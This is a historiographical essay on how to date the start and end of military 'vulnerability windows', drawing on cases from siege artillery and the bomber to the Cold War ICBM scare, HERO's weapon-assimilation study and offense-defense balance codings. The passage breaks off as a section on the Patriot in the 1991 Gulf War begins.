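# Measuring and comparing vulnerability windows across military history

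## What a vulnerability window is

A vulnerability window is the period after a new means of attack becomes effective and before there is an effective defense against it. Military history has many such windows. The year a historian picks as the start of a window is called the breakthrough date, and the year picked as its end is the closing date. The lag is the number of years between them.

A counter is any defense that reduces the harm an attack does, including equipment, tactics, organization and shelter. Britain's best counter to German submarines in 1917 was to sail merchant ships in escorted groups, which was more a new routine than a new weapon. Many counters are partial counters, which reduce the harm but leave a substantial share of it.

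The definition uses the word "effective" twice, and the measured lag depends on how the researcher interprets it each time. In an invented example, an army builds a working prototype of a new weapon in year 6, adopts it as standard equipment in year 10 and first uses it in battle in year 14. Its enemy improvises a first counter in year 15, gets that counter to most of its units by year 19 and reduces its losses to a tolerable level in year 27. Any of the first three years could be the breakthrough date and any of the last three the closing date, so there are nine ways to measure the lag.

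| Window starts at | Ends at first counter (year 15) | Ends at wide fielding (year 19) | Ends at tolerable losses (year 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (year 6) | 9 years | 13 years | 21 years |
| Adoption (year 10) | 5 years | 9 years | 17 years |
| First use (year 14) | 1 year | 5 years | 13 years |

Two historians could agree on all six dates and still report that the defense took one year or twenty-one, depending on which dates they measured between. Here, thirteen years passed from the prototype to wide fielding, and also from first use to tolerable losses, so a thirteen-year figure for each of two weapons may describe different intervals.

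The definition requires both the means of attack and the defense to be effective, which hardly describes a prototype that no unit owns or a counter that a few units have improvised. It therefore somewhat favors the later dates for each, but leaves much open to dispute.

### The offense-defense balance and the attacker's learning time

Political scientists have written far more about the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy or cheap attacking is relative to defending, than about vulnerability windows. A vulnerability window should not be defined as just a period when that balance favors the attacker, because the balance describes a given moment and a window is a duration. Scholars also disagree about how to define the balance. Some define it by the superiority in forces an attacker needs to conquer a defender, and others by what each side has to spend to offset the other's spending.

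Suppose the balance is measured in forces, and an attacker needs three times the defender's strength before a new weapon appears, one and a half times once the weapon is in use, and three times again after a counter has spread. Each ratio measures the balance at one time. The window is the number of years the ratio stays at one and a half, which can't be worked out from the ratio alone.

A vulnerability window can also differ from the offense-defense balance in scope. A window concerns a particular kind of attack and the defenses against it, whereas writers on the balance usually mean all warfare in a period, or at least all land warfare. Bombers might get through at will in a decade when armies on the ground can barely advance. The end of a window may not restore the earlier balance either, because the defender may be able to make the attack bearable only by giving up so much that the attacker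 is still better off than before.

The time an attacker needs to learn to use a weapon can also be mistaken for the lag. Armies tend to fit a new weapon into their existing tactics, and they can take many years to reach assimilation, the point at which a force has worked the weapon into its tactics and organization and uses it well. *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study by the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization for the US Army, covers such delays. A long delay can go with a short window, because an attacker that learns slowly gives the enemy time to prepare.

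If the invented army used its weapon clumsily until year 20, learning took ten years from adoption. A window that starts in year 20 lasts seven years if it ends when losses become tolerable. If it ends when the counter is widely fielded, the lag is minus one year, because most of the enemy's units had the counter a year before the army could use the weapon well. It would then be more sensible to say there was no window.

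### The Cold War "window of vulnerability"

The phrase usually has a narrower meaning. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, "window of vulnerability" meant a period when a Soviet first strike could supposedly destroy America's land-based nuclear missiles. Time's *Closing a Window, Slowly*, a news story about President Reagan's decision to build the MX missile and the B-1 bomber, described the threat roughly as the public knew it. Soviet missiles were getting larger and more accurate, and soon the land-based force would not be safe from them.

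The fear had a technical basis. The United States kept about 1,000 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos, which only a very close nuclear explosion could destroy. In 1974 the Soviet Union began to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each able to hit a different target, so in principle a few missiles could threaten many silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) recounts that participants in the American debate often assumed the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of the silo-based force with as few as 210 of their 1,400 ICBMs.

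Those who raised the alarm expected the window to open in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union would have missiles accurate enough to hit silos, and to close in the mid to late 1980s, when the United States would field new missiles of its own. *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981), an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the window as lasting through much of the decade and attributes a forecast of five to seven perilous years to Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state.

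So this window had a start, an end and a length, like any other, but it was unusual because both dates were forecasts and only one part of one country's forces was at risk. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), a panel that Reagan appointed to decide the future of the ICBMs, accepted that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all of the American silos using only a portion of their own missiles. It did not think this left the country open to a disarming attack, because the United States also had submarines and bombers, and it argued for assessing all three forces together.

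Part of the commission's argument was about timing. Soviet missiles fired from submarines close to the American coast would reach the bomber bases much sooner than Soviet ICBMs could reach the silos. If Soviet planners wanted everything to explode at once, they would have to launch the ICBMs first and hold back the submarines' missiles, and in the meantime most of the alert bombers would take off. If they launched everything at once, the bomber bases would be destroyed more than a quarter of an hour before any warhead reached a silo, and the Soviets could not be confident that the American ICBMs would still be in their silos by then. If the commission was right, the United States already had a counter in its combination of bombers and ICBMs, because no attacker could catch both by surprise.

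It later turned out that the breakthrough had not happened either. Podvig worked from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry in the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee. The crucial quantity was the missiles' circular error probable, the radius within which half of the warheads land. American intelligence estimated it at 220 to 280 meters for the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s. Soviet planners, using their own flight tests, put it at 350 to 400 meters.

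By the usual rule of thumb, a warhead's lethality against a hardened target varies with the inverse square of its miss distance, so an error of this size made the missiles look more than twice as dangerous as they were. The Soviet Union did not deploy missiles with an accuracy of 220 meters until 1988. Podvig estimated that in 1991 its force's ability to destroy silos barely reached the level that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier, and he concluded that the window never existed. His figures are somewhat uncertain because the test flights covered about 6,300 kilometers and a real attack would have covered 8,000 to 9,000. But a longer flight would most likely make the missiles less accurate, which would strengthen his conclusion.

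If one takes the alarmists' own markers, the dates come out backwards. The United States deployed the MX in 1986, so the event that was supposed to close the window came about five years before the capability that was supposed to open it. (The MX went into the same old silos, so on a stricter view it closed nothing.)

The Soviet Union and China may have faced a real window. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2024), in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, argues that the MX and the submarine-launched Trident II, which followed in 1990, made Soviet and Chinese silos vulnerable, and that both countries responded by putting many of their ICBMs on mobile launchers. The Soviet dates do not quite fit that explanation. According to Podvig, work on the truck-mounted Topol missile began in 1977, and deployment began in 1985, the year before the MX. By 1990 the Soviet Union had 321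 of its 1,398 ICBMs on roads or railways. About a quarter of the force therefore had a counter almost as soon as the threat appeared, but the missiles still in silos had no such protection, so the lag depends on which missiles are considered.

Political scientists have since broadened the phrase further to cover any period in which a state's power is about to decline relative to a rival's. Such a window can open because of changes in an economy or an alliance, even without a new weapon.

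### Why anyone wants the number, and where it could come from

Measuring vulnerability windows is most obviously useful to people who plan defenses. A ministry can get by on stopgaps if it expects to be exposed for two years, but probably not if it expects twenty. Mistakes have serious consequences. The Pentagon planned to respond to the feared window by shuttling 200 MX missiles among 5,000 shelters on 8,000 miles of specially built road, so that the Soviets would never know which shelters were occupied. Nevada and Utah refused to host it. The Pentagon instead put 50 of the missiles into existing silos and, as an interim measure, adopted a posture in which the United States could launch its silo-based missiles while an attack was still on its way. Von Hippel points out that this posture was still in effect in 2024, and with it the danger of a launch on a false alarm.

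Students of war also want the number, to test several theories that states are more likely to fight when attacking is easy or when they hold an advantage they expect to lose. In 1914 German leaders argued that war would go better for them then than in two or three years, once France and Russia had finished expanding their armies. Japan's naval chief of staff made much the same case about the United States in September 1941. Both cases involved changes in the size of forces more than new weapons, but the same reasoning applies to new weapons. To test the theories, researchers need to know whether the advantage was real and how long it would have lasted, and they need to date it from evidence other than the war it is supposed to explain. A historian who dates the end of a window to the year attacks stopped succeeding, and then cites the end of the window as the reason they stopped, has not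 tested the theory.

Forecasters want to know the typical lag in past cases so that they can use it as a base rate for a new technology, currently most often artificial intelligence.

These people probably don't all want the same lag. In the invented example, a planner would probably count from the prototype, the earliest possible warning, to the year most units had the counter, which gives 13 years. Someone testing a theory of war cares about the years in which the weapon was in use and largely unanswered. That gives 5 years, or 13 if the weapon counts as answered only once losses are tolerable. A forecaster could use almost any start and end events, as long as they are the same for every past case and people will recognize the starting event when it happens to the new technology.

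Two kinds of scholarship provide partial evidence about vulnerability windows. Studies of weapon adoption, like that of the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, give dates for when armies acquired weapons and learned to use them, which helps with the start of a window but not its end. Codings of whole eras, such as the political scientist Jack Levy's survey of how historians had classified them, sort decades or centuries into ones that favored attack and ones that favored defense, but don't give dates for when a defense against any particular weapon began to work. Neither is a dataset of defensive lags, so anyone who starts from them still has to search each weapon's history for a closing date and decide each time what counts as an effective defense.

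## Which year counts as the breakthrough

A historian can date a weapon's arrival to at least six moments: when someone has the idea, when someone builds a working prototype, when an army adopts the weapon, when troops first use it in battle, when the army learns to use it well, and when the people it threatens realize they are in danger. Several of these moments fell in 1945 for the atomic bomb, but the idea of the tank came centuries before the people it threatened recognized the danger.

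### Ideas, prototypes, adoption and alarm

The year of the idea is the easiest to dismiss. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci thought of the tank and the airplane about four centuries before anyone could build either. The time between imagining a weapon and being able to build it may interest a historian of invention, but nobody needs a defense against the weapon during that time.

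A working prototype gives planners the earliest warning, but the warning can come long before any danger because armies often ignore prototypes. Major Patrick Ferguson of the British army invented a serviceable breech-loading rifle in 1776, yet most infantry kept using muzzle-loaders until Prussia's war with Austria in 1866. The Austro-Hungarian army rejected what HERO considered a workable tank in 1911, five years before the British used tanks in battle.

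It can also be unclear which prototype to count. The Prussians won the war of 1866 with the needle gun, a breechloader. According to HERO, its designer, von Dreyse, perfected it in 1841. Starting from Ferguson instead of von Dreyse makes the lag 65 years longer.

Adoption shows that an army wanted the weapon enough to pay for it. It is probably the best suited of the six dates to large datasets, because purchases leave records. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) introduced data on when every state adopted each of 29 arms technologies between 1816 and 2023. A weapon has a separate adoption date for each state that acquires it, and a defender should care about the date for its own likely enemies, which may be decades after the first. An army can also adopt a weapon without having much of it. The Union bought repeating breechloaders for part of its forces in the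 American Civil War but fought mostly with single-shot muzzle-loaders.

First use in combat shows that someone has used the weapon against an enemy who fights back. It is useful for testing theories about war, and many historians treat it as the natural starting point. This section ends by assessing that choice, after presenting some real dates.

A lag counted from the moment defenders recognize the threat measures their reaction time. This may suit a ministry that already knows what it is facing, since its predecessors' years of ignorance no longer matter to it. But it leaves out the time defenders wasted before they recognized the threat. The South African War of 1899–1902 and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 showed what machine guns, entrenchments and quick-firing artillery could do to massed attacks, and HERO found that neither war had led to an adequate rethinking by 1914. Recognition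 can also come too early, as it did in the American alarm over Soviet missiles.

### What HERO measured

HERO's 1964 study focused mainly on the remaining date, assimilation. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality*, the study came about because the US Army wanted unclassified history to go with the 45 classified studies of tactical nuclear weapons it was working through. The Army did not know how to use these new weapons on a battlefield, so it asked, among other things, how long armies had taken to learn to use new weapons in the past.

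Trevor Dupuy, the retired colonel who ran HERO, directed the work and compiled the conclusions from 58 papers by 21 authors. The planning conference was in May 1964 and the report was ready in October. HERO warned in the introduction that it had too little time to be sure the result was definitive.

The study covers 18 major advances in lethality, by which HERO meant weapons that changed the nature of warfare. Four are from what it called the age of muscle: the long Macedonian pike of about 359 BC, the Roman short sword, the English longbow and the Mongol bow. Four more are from the age of gunpowder: the first cannon, the arquebus (an early handgun), the improved muskets and artillery of the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus, and the flintlock with a bayonet. The other ten appeared between the 1840s and 1945: the conical rifle bullet, the breech-loading rifle, breech-loading field artillery,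 the machine gun, the high-explosive shell, the magazine rifle, the tank, the fighter-bomber, the ballistic missile and the atomic bomb.

HERO picked these by judging what each weapon could do, because casualty counts mislead once armies adapt. The Union army lost 21.3 men killed in action per thousand per year in the Civil War, while American troops in the First World War lost 12.0 despite facing far deadlier weapons.

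The study divides a weapon's early life into three stages. Invention is the creation of a workable prototype. Adoption is the decision of an armed force to take up a weapon derived from it. Assimilation is complete when tactics, organization and doctrine make adequate use of what the weapon can do, and HERO set four criteria for it:

- The users employ the weapon confidently, under a doctrine that coordinates it with their other weapons.
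- They use it flexibly, and with consistent effect, on the offensive.
- They can deal with countermeasures, including ones they did not anticipate.
- Their own casualties fall sharply, often while they inflict disproportionate losses on the enemy.

The study gives two figures: 15 to 20 years from invention to adoption, and about 20 years from introduction to assimilation. The first is doubtful because it appears only in the summary at the front of the report. In the chapters and conclusions, 15 to 20 years is instead the time between the end of a major war and the appearance of the next group of new weapons. HERO attributed this delay to tight budgets, leftover stocks and senior officers who were satisfied with the weapons they had fought with. That interval starts before the weapon exists, so the two figures can't be added to conclude that armies need 35 to 40 years to get from invention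 to assimilation.

The second figure is better supported. HERO counted the 20 years from a weapon's first experimental adoption, described them as about one generation, and found that the interval had barely changed in a century even though inventions were coming faster. The figure applies only with imaginative leadership, good coordination of the nation's resources, and a chance to learn from combat. Before about 1830 these were often missing and assimilation was slower. Troops with the arquebus, for instance, took decades to work out that the front rank could fire and then walk to the rear to reload while the next rank fired.

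Individual cases vary a good deal even in modern times. HERO credited the German infantry tactics of 1918 with completing the assimilation of the rifle, the machine gun and the high-explosive shell, and the German armored doctrine of 1939–40 with doing the same for the tank and the fighter-bomber. The following intervals run from each weapon's appearance to those dates.

| Weapon | Appeared | Fully assimilated | Years |
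|---|---|---|---|
| Conical rifle bullet | 1849 | 1918 | 69 |
| Machine gun | about 1885 | 1918 | about 33 |
| High-explosive shell | 1886 | 1918 | 32 |
| Magazine rifle | about 1895 | 1918 | about 23 |
| Tank | 1916 | 1939–40 | 23–24 |
| Fighter-bomber | 1917 | 1939–40 | 22–23 |

Some of the excess over 20 years is the wait for adoption, which HERO's figure leaves out. That wait can't explain the rifle bullet's excess, because the bullet was the main infantry ammunition of the American Civil War, more than fifty years before 1918. A looser standard of assimilation would bring the bullet closer to the average, and the standard is already rather loose. HERO conceded that it is fairly easy to find a time when an army had plainly not assimilated a weapon, and almost as easy to find one when it had, but harder to say exactly when the change was complete.

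### The attacker's delay inside the defender's lag

All these figures describe the weapon's owner, but they become part of the defender's lag if the count starts early. A window that runs from invention to an effective counter has three parts: invention to adoption, adoption to assimilation, and assimilation to the counter. HERO studied the first two. The third can be very short or even negative, as it was for the invented army. HERO suspected that small units in wartime adapt faster when countering a new weapon than when exploiting one. Such units had learned to defend with the machine gun and the repeating rifle years before they learned to attack with them.

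For example, the first German offensive of 1918, on March 21, used the new infantry tactics on a large scale against the British and advanced as much as 40 miles in 15 days. Four more followed, and all failed. HERO blamed exhausted troops, and artillery and supplies that could not keep up, but also said the Allies quickly saw what the Germans were doing and took adequate countermeasures. On August 8 the Allies attacked with their own version of the same tactics. The window therefore lasted less than five months if it opened when the Germans had finally assimilated the machine gun and the high-explosive shell, but about 33 years if it opened when Hiram Maxim built his machine gun.

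The tank followed a similar course. In a reply to a reader of the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*, the historian Shawn Woodford estimated that blitzkrieg gave Germany an advantage for perhaps two years, because its opponents were already well on the way to their own versions. If that advantage began in 1940, it ended in 1942, 26 years after the first tank attack, and 24 of those 26 years passed before any army could use the tank to full effect. This calculation is crude because most of those years were peaceful, and because the British invented the tank but the Germans assimilated it, so no single attacker was learning throughout. Still, a lag of a quarter of a century, counted from invention, may mostly reflect how slowly attackers learn.

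Starting the window at assimilation works badly as a general rule because of HERO's own criteria. One requires the users to be able to deal with countermeasures, so a weapon that met a good counter early might never qualify, and some of the shortest windows would be missing from the record. Another requires success on the offensive, which would date the machine gun's breakthrough to 1918, after it had helped to hold the Western Front in stalemate for three years. Starting at assimilation does fit the word "effective", and it suits a commander who wants to know how long an army at its best can expect to keep its advantage.

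The atomic bomb fits the criteria worst. HERO regarded it as the only weapon that had ever changed the balance of power by its mere existence, but found that by 1953, eight years after Hiroshima, the assimilation of nuclear weapons into ground combat had only just begun. Under a strict reading of the criteria, the bomb's window had not yet opened by then.

Dupuy later used an even stricter standard. According to the Dupuy Institute, in 1980 he listed just six tactical systems, from Alexander the Great's to the blitzkrieg, in which weapons and tactics were obviously well matched and won decisive results with small losses. If a window has to start with a system like that, military history contains very few windows.

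### Two weapons with the closing date held fixed

The anti-ship missile and the bomber show how much the start date matters. This comparison leaves disputes over the closing date for later, so it uses one provisional closing date for each weapon and varies only the start date.

The Soviet P-15 missile, which NATO called the Styx, was small enough for a fast patrol boat to carry and powerful enough to sink a destroyer. It entered Soviet service in about 1960. On October 21, 1967, Egyptian boats fired Styx missiles at the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said and sank it, which astonished navies around the world. In October 1973 Israeli missile boats fought Egyptian and Syrian boats armed with the same missile. The Israeli boats used jamming and decoys, and the Styx did not sink any of them. That makes 1973 a reasonable closing date for the vulnerability window, at least for Israel and this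 missile.

German airships began bombing Britain in January 1915, and German airplanes bombed London by daylight in June 1917. On November 10, 1932, Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader and a former prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through." In the summer of 1940, Germany tried to defeat Britain from the air. HERO dated the defensive use of radar to 1938 and considered it a major factor in Britain's decisive victory in the Battle of Britain. The provisional closing date is therefore 1940.

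| Weapon and closing date | Window starts at | Year | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile (1973) | Soviet service entry | about 1960 | about 13 years |
| | Sinking of the Eilat | 1967 | 6 years |
| Bomber (1940) | First airship raids on Britain | 1915 | 25 years |
| | Daylight airplane raids on London | 1917 | 23 years |
| | Baldwin's warning | 1932 | 8 years |
| | Air campaign against Britain | 1940 | 0 years |

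The choice of starting event can change the comparison even when every date is correct. If both windows start at an early use in combat, the bomber went unanswered about four times as long as the missile. If the bomber's window starts with the first full-scale campaign, it had no window. Someone who dated the missile from service entry and the bomber from Baldwin's speech would conclude that the missile was harder to stop.

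Some of the bomber's four starting dates are better than others. The 25-year figure, which starts in 1915, treats hydrogen airships and metal airplanes as the same means of attack. This makes sense only if the subject is air attack on cities in general. On a narrower definition, the airship's window had closed by the end of 1916, because British fighters with incendiary ammunition had made raids very dangerous for airship crews, and the bombers of 1940 belong to a later window.

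Baldwin's speech is a better marker of alarm than of capability, because he was talking about what the next war would be like. The eight years after it are a fair estimate of how long Britain took to get from political recognition of the threat to a defense that worked by day. But the choice of speaker is somewhat arbitrary, since airmen had given similar warnings for years and a minister's speech is easier to find.

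A start in 1940 has the opposite fault, because the bomber affected events before the campaign began. HERO argued that the threat of air attack on civilians helped Hitler to consolidate his control of Central Europe, as was evident at Munich in 1938. HERO added that the bomber soon turned out to be somewhat overrated, though still far more effective than many conservative officers had expected. So vulnerability to bombing, or belief in it, harmed the defenders at least two years before the table has the window opening and closing. The zero is best read as the result of a single contest, in which radar-guided fighters defeated the bomber in their first full-scale daylight meeting.

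### Is first combat use the only objective start?

The missile's two lags differ by seven years, during which little happened and nobody fired a Styx at an enemy ship. Some historians would say this is no reason to prefer the earlier date. First use is public, often dated to the day, and can be identified without judging whether a doctrine was adequate or a minister was sufficiently worried. It also provides real evidence about the weapon. HERO called peacetime tests weak and war the soldier's "authoritative and critical test," and the overestimate of Soviet missile accuracy in the 1970s shows how wrong people can be about a weapon that nobody has used.

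The date of first major use depends on when a war happens, which has little to do with the weapon or the defense. HERO gave the example of a French officer commissioned in 1872 at the age of 21, who would not have faced a European enemy until 1914, when he was 63 and at the end of his career. The machine gun, the high-explosive shell and the magazine rifle all appeared during that long peace among the great powers, while the tank and the fighter-bomber appeared in the middle of a war. Comparing adoption dates with first major use would show a long wait for the first three weapons and almost none for the other two, and the difference would come from the timing of European wars.

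First use is the steadier starting point for measuring the lag when combat prompts defenders to act, and service entry is steadier when they act on advance knowledge. For example, Egypt might have first fired the Styx at an Israeli ship in 1962 instead of 1967. If Israel learned only from losses, and needed six years to recover from one, it would have had its counter in 1968. The lag from first use would still be six years, but the lag from service entry would fall from thirteen to eight. If Israel was instead working from intelligence about the missile, the counter would still have arrived in 1973, so the lag from service entry would stay at thirteen years and the lag from first use would rise from six to eleven. Israel seems to have acted on both intelligence and losses. It had ordered its own missile boats before it lost the Eilat, and the first was already afloat, but the sinking can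 only have added urgency.

First use is also less objective than it looks, because someone has to decide which use counts. HERO's main report dates the needle gun's debut to Prussia's war with Denmark in 1864, and one of its annexes dates the first full-scale test to 1866, but Prussian troops had carried the gun against German revolutionaries in 1849. An Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya in 1911, four years before the airship raids on Britain, and German aircraft sank warships with radio-guided bombs in 1943, 24 years before the sinking of the Eilat. Counting from those events would lengthen the bomber's lag to 29 years and the missile's to 30. The usual reason for ignoring them is that they were too small or too different to matter. That may well be right, but it is the kind of judgment that first use was supposed to avoid. Early uses may not even alert anyone.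 As HERO observed, the major powers tended to ignore the lessons of wars in minor theaters or between minor powers.

Some weapons have never been used in war, so a list that starts every window at first combat use would leave them out. It would omit the nuclear-armed intercontinental missile, which was behind the original "window of vulnerability," and the decades of work on defending against it.

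The most defensible start is probably the year in which a particular attacker first had enough working weapons to seriously harm a particular defender, whether or not the two were at war. This is close to the year of adoption, but it also depends on the number of weapons and how well they performed, so it fits the requirement that the means of attack be effective. Combat is then evidence for the date. The sinking of the Eilat proved that the Styx worked, but the missile had been in service for about seven years and had presumably worked for some time before that. For Israel, the relevant year is when Egypt's missile boats were ready for action, in the early or middle 1960s, which makes the lag roughly ten years.

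## Which year counts as an effective defense

The closing dates used so far for the anti-ship missile and the bomber, 1973 and 1940, are both years when a defense succeeded in battle. A historian could also end a window when someone demonstrates a counter, when a force fields it, when most of the people exposed to the attack have it, or when attackers give up the method.

Britain's defense against daylight bombing reached four of these five points within six years. In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt and a colleague picked up radio echoes from a bomber flying near Daventry. Britain used radar for defense in 1938 and won in the summer of 1940. By the end of that autumn the Germans had mostly switched to bombing at night.

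| Window ends when | Britain and the daylight bomber | Years after Baldwin's warning of 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone demonstrates the counter | 1935 | 3 |
| A force fields it | 1938 | 6 |
| It succeeds in combat | Summer 1940 | 8 |
| Attackers give up the method | Autumn 1940 | 8 |
| Most of those exposed have it | No clear year | Unclear |

A successful demonstration is a low standard for an effective defense. The Daventry experiment proved that radio could detect an airplane, but Britain still had no radar stations, no control rooms and no way to guide a fighter to its target. A fielding date, like a weapon's adoption date, is easy to find, but it doesn't show whether the equipment works. Success in combat does, but using that standard requires a war and reliable records of the results.

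Of the five, the spread of a counter is probably closest to what people mean by being safe from an attack, but its date depends on who counts as exposed. Britain was fairly well covered by 1940. Warsaw in 1939, Rotterdam in 1940 and Belgrade in 1941 had nothing comparable, and German bombers devastated all three.

Attackers usually know their own losses better than anyone else, so their decision to stop is good evidence that the defense was effective. But they may stop for reasons unrelated to the defense, and the historian has to define the method they gave up. Germany gave up massed daylight raids on Britain in 1940 but kept bombing London at night until May 1941.

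### Siege guns and the bastioned fortress

The choice of end date changes the lag by five years for Britain and the bomber. In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), Jack Levy found a difference of more than a century for siege artillery. He collected the verdicts of military historians and strategists on whether each period's technology favored attack or defense.

His authorities agreed that siege artillery gave attackers the advantage from about 1450. Heavy guns could knock down medieval walls, which were fairly thin and built tall to keep out men with ladders. French guns helped retake the castles of Normandy in 1449–50, and Ottoman guns breached the walls of Constantinople in 1453.

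The counter was a new kind of fortress, which historians call the *trace italienne*. Its walls were low and thick, with packed earth behind them to absorb shot. Angular bastions jutted from the walls so that guns on each could sweep the ground in front of its neighbors, leaving attackers no shelter at the foot of the wall.

Some of the authorities Levy cites date the end of the offense's lead to about 1525, when the new fortifications appeared. Others date it to about 1650. The window therefore lasted about 75 or 200 years, even though both groups agree on the weapon and on when it became effective.

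The two groups may differ because they used different end dates from the list above. Pisa held off French guns in 1500 with an earth rampart behind its old wall. Counting that demonstration of the principle would make the lag only 50 years. By the 1520s engineers were building proper bastions in parts of Italy. Antwerp began its bastioned circuit in the 1540s, and Louis XIV's engineer Vauban was still improving the design and fortifying France's frontiers late in the seventeenth century. On this reading, 1525 is roughly when some defenders had the new defense, and 1650 is roughly when most of those exposed had it.

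Later scholars have not settled which date is right. In a 1997 draft, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, the political scientist James Fearon attributed the endless sieges after 1648 mainly to seventeenth-century improvements in fortification, which he thought more than made up for the power of artillery. That fits the later date. But Fearon also noted that the historian Michael Howard saw a robust advantage for the defense by 1525 and credited it partly to firepower, particularly muskets. Muskets stop infantry and cavalry in the open but do little to protect a wall from cannon. If some of the authorities who chose 1525 had muskets in mind, the 75-year and 200-year figures measure the time until two different defenses arrived.

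### How far the historians agree

Levy also counted the years on which his authorities agreed between 1495 and 1945. They agreed that the offense was ahead for 55 of those 450 years and that the defense was ahead for at most 130. The remaining years, at least 265 or 59 percent of the total, were uncertain.

Siege artillery's lead from 1495 to 1525 accounts for 30 of the 55 years in which offense is agreed to have led. Disagreement over when fortresses ended that lead leaves another 125 years in doubt, nearly half of the uncertain total.

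Social scientists often have two people sort the same cases separately, using the same written rule, and then count how often they agree. Some agreement comes from luck, so the usual scores subtract it. Suppose two coders each label five of ten half-centuries "offense" and five "defense." By chance they would agree on about five. If they agree on eight, that is three more than chance out of a possible five more, which gives a score of 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

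Levy's authorities had no common rule, divided history into different periods, and defined the offense-defense balance differently. Levy found writers defining it by the ease of conquering territory, the character of the weapons, the resources an attacker needs, and the incentive to strike first. Two historians could agree on everything that happened at a seventeenth-century siege and still classify the century differently, so some of the 265 uncertain years may reflect differences in definition.

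The consensus years have the opposite problem. Levy worried that historians copy one another, in which case ten books that agree might contain only one independent judgment. The later literature gives some grounds for this worry. The two best-known attempts to code the balance since Levy's, which the next part of this section describes, both cite Howard's *War in European History* and the same book by Robert Osgood and Robert Tucker. Their agreement that the defense was strong in the eighteenth century therefore doesn't come from two independent readings of the evidence, and even the count of 185 consensus years may be too high.

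Levy also pointed out that the perceived balance can differ from the actual one. Before 1914 most European general staffs expected to win quickly by attacking, but their armies then spent years stuck in trenches. Before 1940 British and French leaders expected a strong defense to hold, but Germany defeated France in six weeks. Anyone who coded the two periods by what leaders believed at the time would get both wrong. A defender's confidence is also poor evidence that a window has closed, since many French officers in 1939 would probably have said that the defense could stop tanks.

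Levy concluded that the concept of the offense-defense balance was too vague and covered too much to be useful in theory.

### Two attempts to do better

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, coded the offense-defense balance anyway, for Europe since 1789. He asked whether military technology and doctrine, geography, and the social order favored attack, whether outside powers stood ready to join the weaker side, and whether defensive alliances were working. He then combined the answers, weighting each factor roughly as standard histories do. The codings below cover only military technology and doctrine.

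| Era | Military realities favored | Leaders thought they favored |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Defenders |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders |
| 1856–71 | In between | In between |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | In between |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Opinion divided |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | In between |

The separate column for beliefs deals with one of Levy's complaints. Van Evera found that wars matched the actual balance loosely and the perceived balance very closely. He admitted his data were sketchy but thought they would have to be very different to reverse the result.

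He called the index "author's estimates," so there is no agreement between coders to examine, and he made the estimates knowing which eras had been violent. His dates are also inconsistent. He coded all of 1919–45 as favoring aggressors, but elsewhere in the article he dated the period of easier conquest from the 1930s, and he also wrote that interwar technology and doctrine favored the defense until the late 1930s. A reader looking for the year when tanks overcame trench defenses could take 1919, 1930 or about 1938 from the same article.

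Fearon agreed with Levy that it is virtually impossible to work out the overall balance by examining weapons and doctrines. Nobody knows how to add up the effects of many inventions at once, average them across countries, or decide whether a given weapon helps attackers. It is hard to say, for example, whether railroads and better roads outweighed the breech-loading rifle in the nineteenth century. Fearon instead judged the balance by how wars turned out. If the wars of a period were long and indecisive, with small changes of territory, the defense had the advantage, and if they were short and decisive, the offense did.

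By this test, the defense was stronger between 1648 and 1789 than between 1815 and 1913. The median war involving a great power lasted four years in the earlier period and less than ten months in the later one. The method depends less on opinion than an index does, since historians mostly agree on how long wars lasted. Fearon acknowledged two drawbacks. Wars are too rare to support a judgment about any particular decade, so he needed intervals of around fifty years. And an invention that made wars more decisive for whichever side was winning would look like an advantage for attackers even if it helped defenders just as much.

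Van Evera and Fearon disagree about the years after Napoleon, although their codings don't flatly contradict each other, because Fearon was comparing two periods and the defense could have been ahead in both. Van Evera argued that conservative governments gave up mass armies after 1815 and so restored the strength of the defense. Fearon replied that if everyone knows how to raise a mass army, keeping a small one only makes a country easier to invade. The disagreement changes the answer to whether war is more common when conquest is easy. Van Evera found more war when leaders believed that conquest was easy. Fearon found that great powers fought each other 20 times in the earlier, more defensive period and 4 times in the later one, and suggested that rulers grew cautious because a decisive defeat could now cost them their thrones. Van Evera granted that this was logically sound but said that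 very few leaders in history gave it as a reason for caution.

Fearon also objected to counting diplomacy in the balance, which Van Evera had done in earlier work. If "defensive diplomacy" contributes to a strong defense, he argued, the claim that a strong defense brings peace comes close to saying that states which try to avoid war have fewer wars. The same problem affects closing dates. If an alliance deters an attacker, a historian who counts the alliance as a defense will consider the window closed, while one who counts only weapons and tactics will consider it open.

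His comments on the tank are the most useful for dating windows. He distinguished between judging a weapon against the defenses that states actually had and against the best defenses they could have had. The two tests might have given opposite answers in the 1930s, since many analysts in the 1970s thought that NATO could hold off a Soviet attack led by tanks. A vulnerability window should be measured against the defenses that states actually had, because the time between a good defense becoming possible and most armies adopting it is part of the lag. A historian who assumes the best response from the start would therefore find no window.

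### The Patriot in the Gulf War

In January 1991 Iraq began firing modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot crews tried to shoot them down. This was the first use of a ballistic missile defense in combat. Because the battle was recent and television crews filmed many of the attempts, it should be easier to judge than a sixteenth-century siege.

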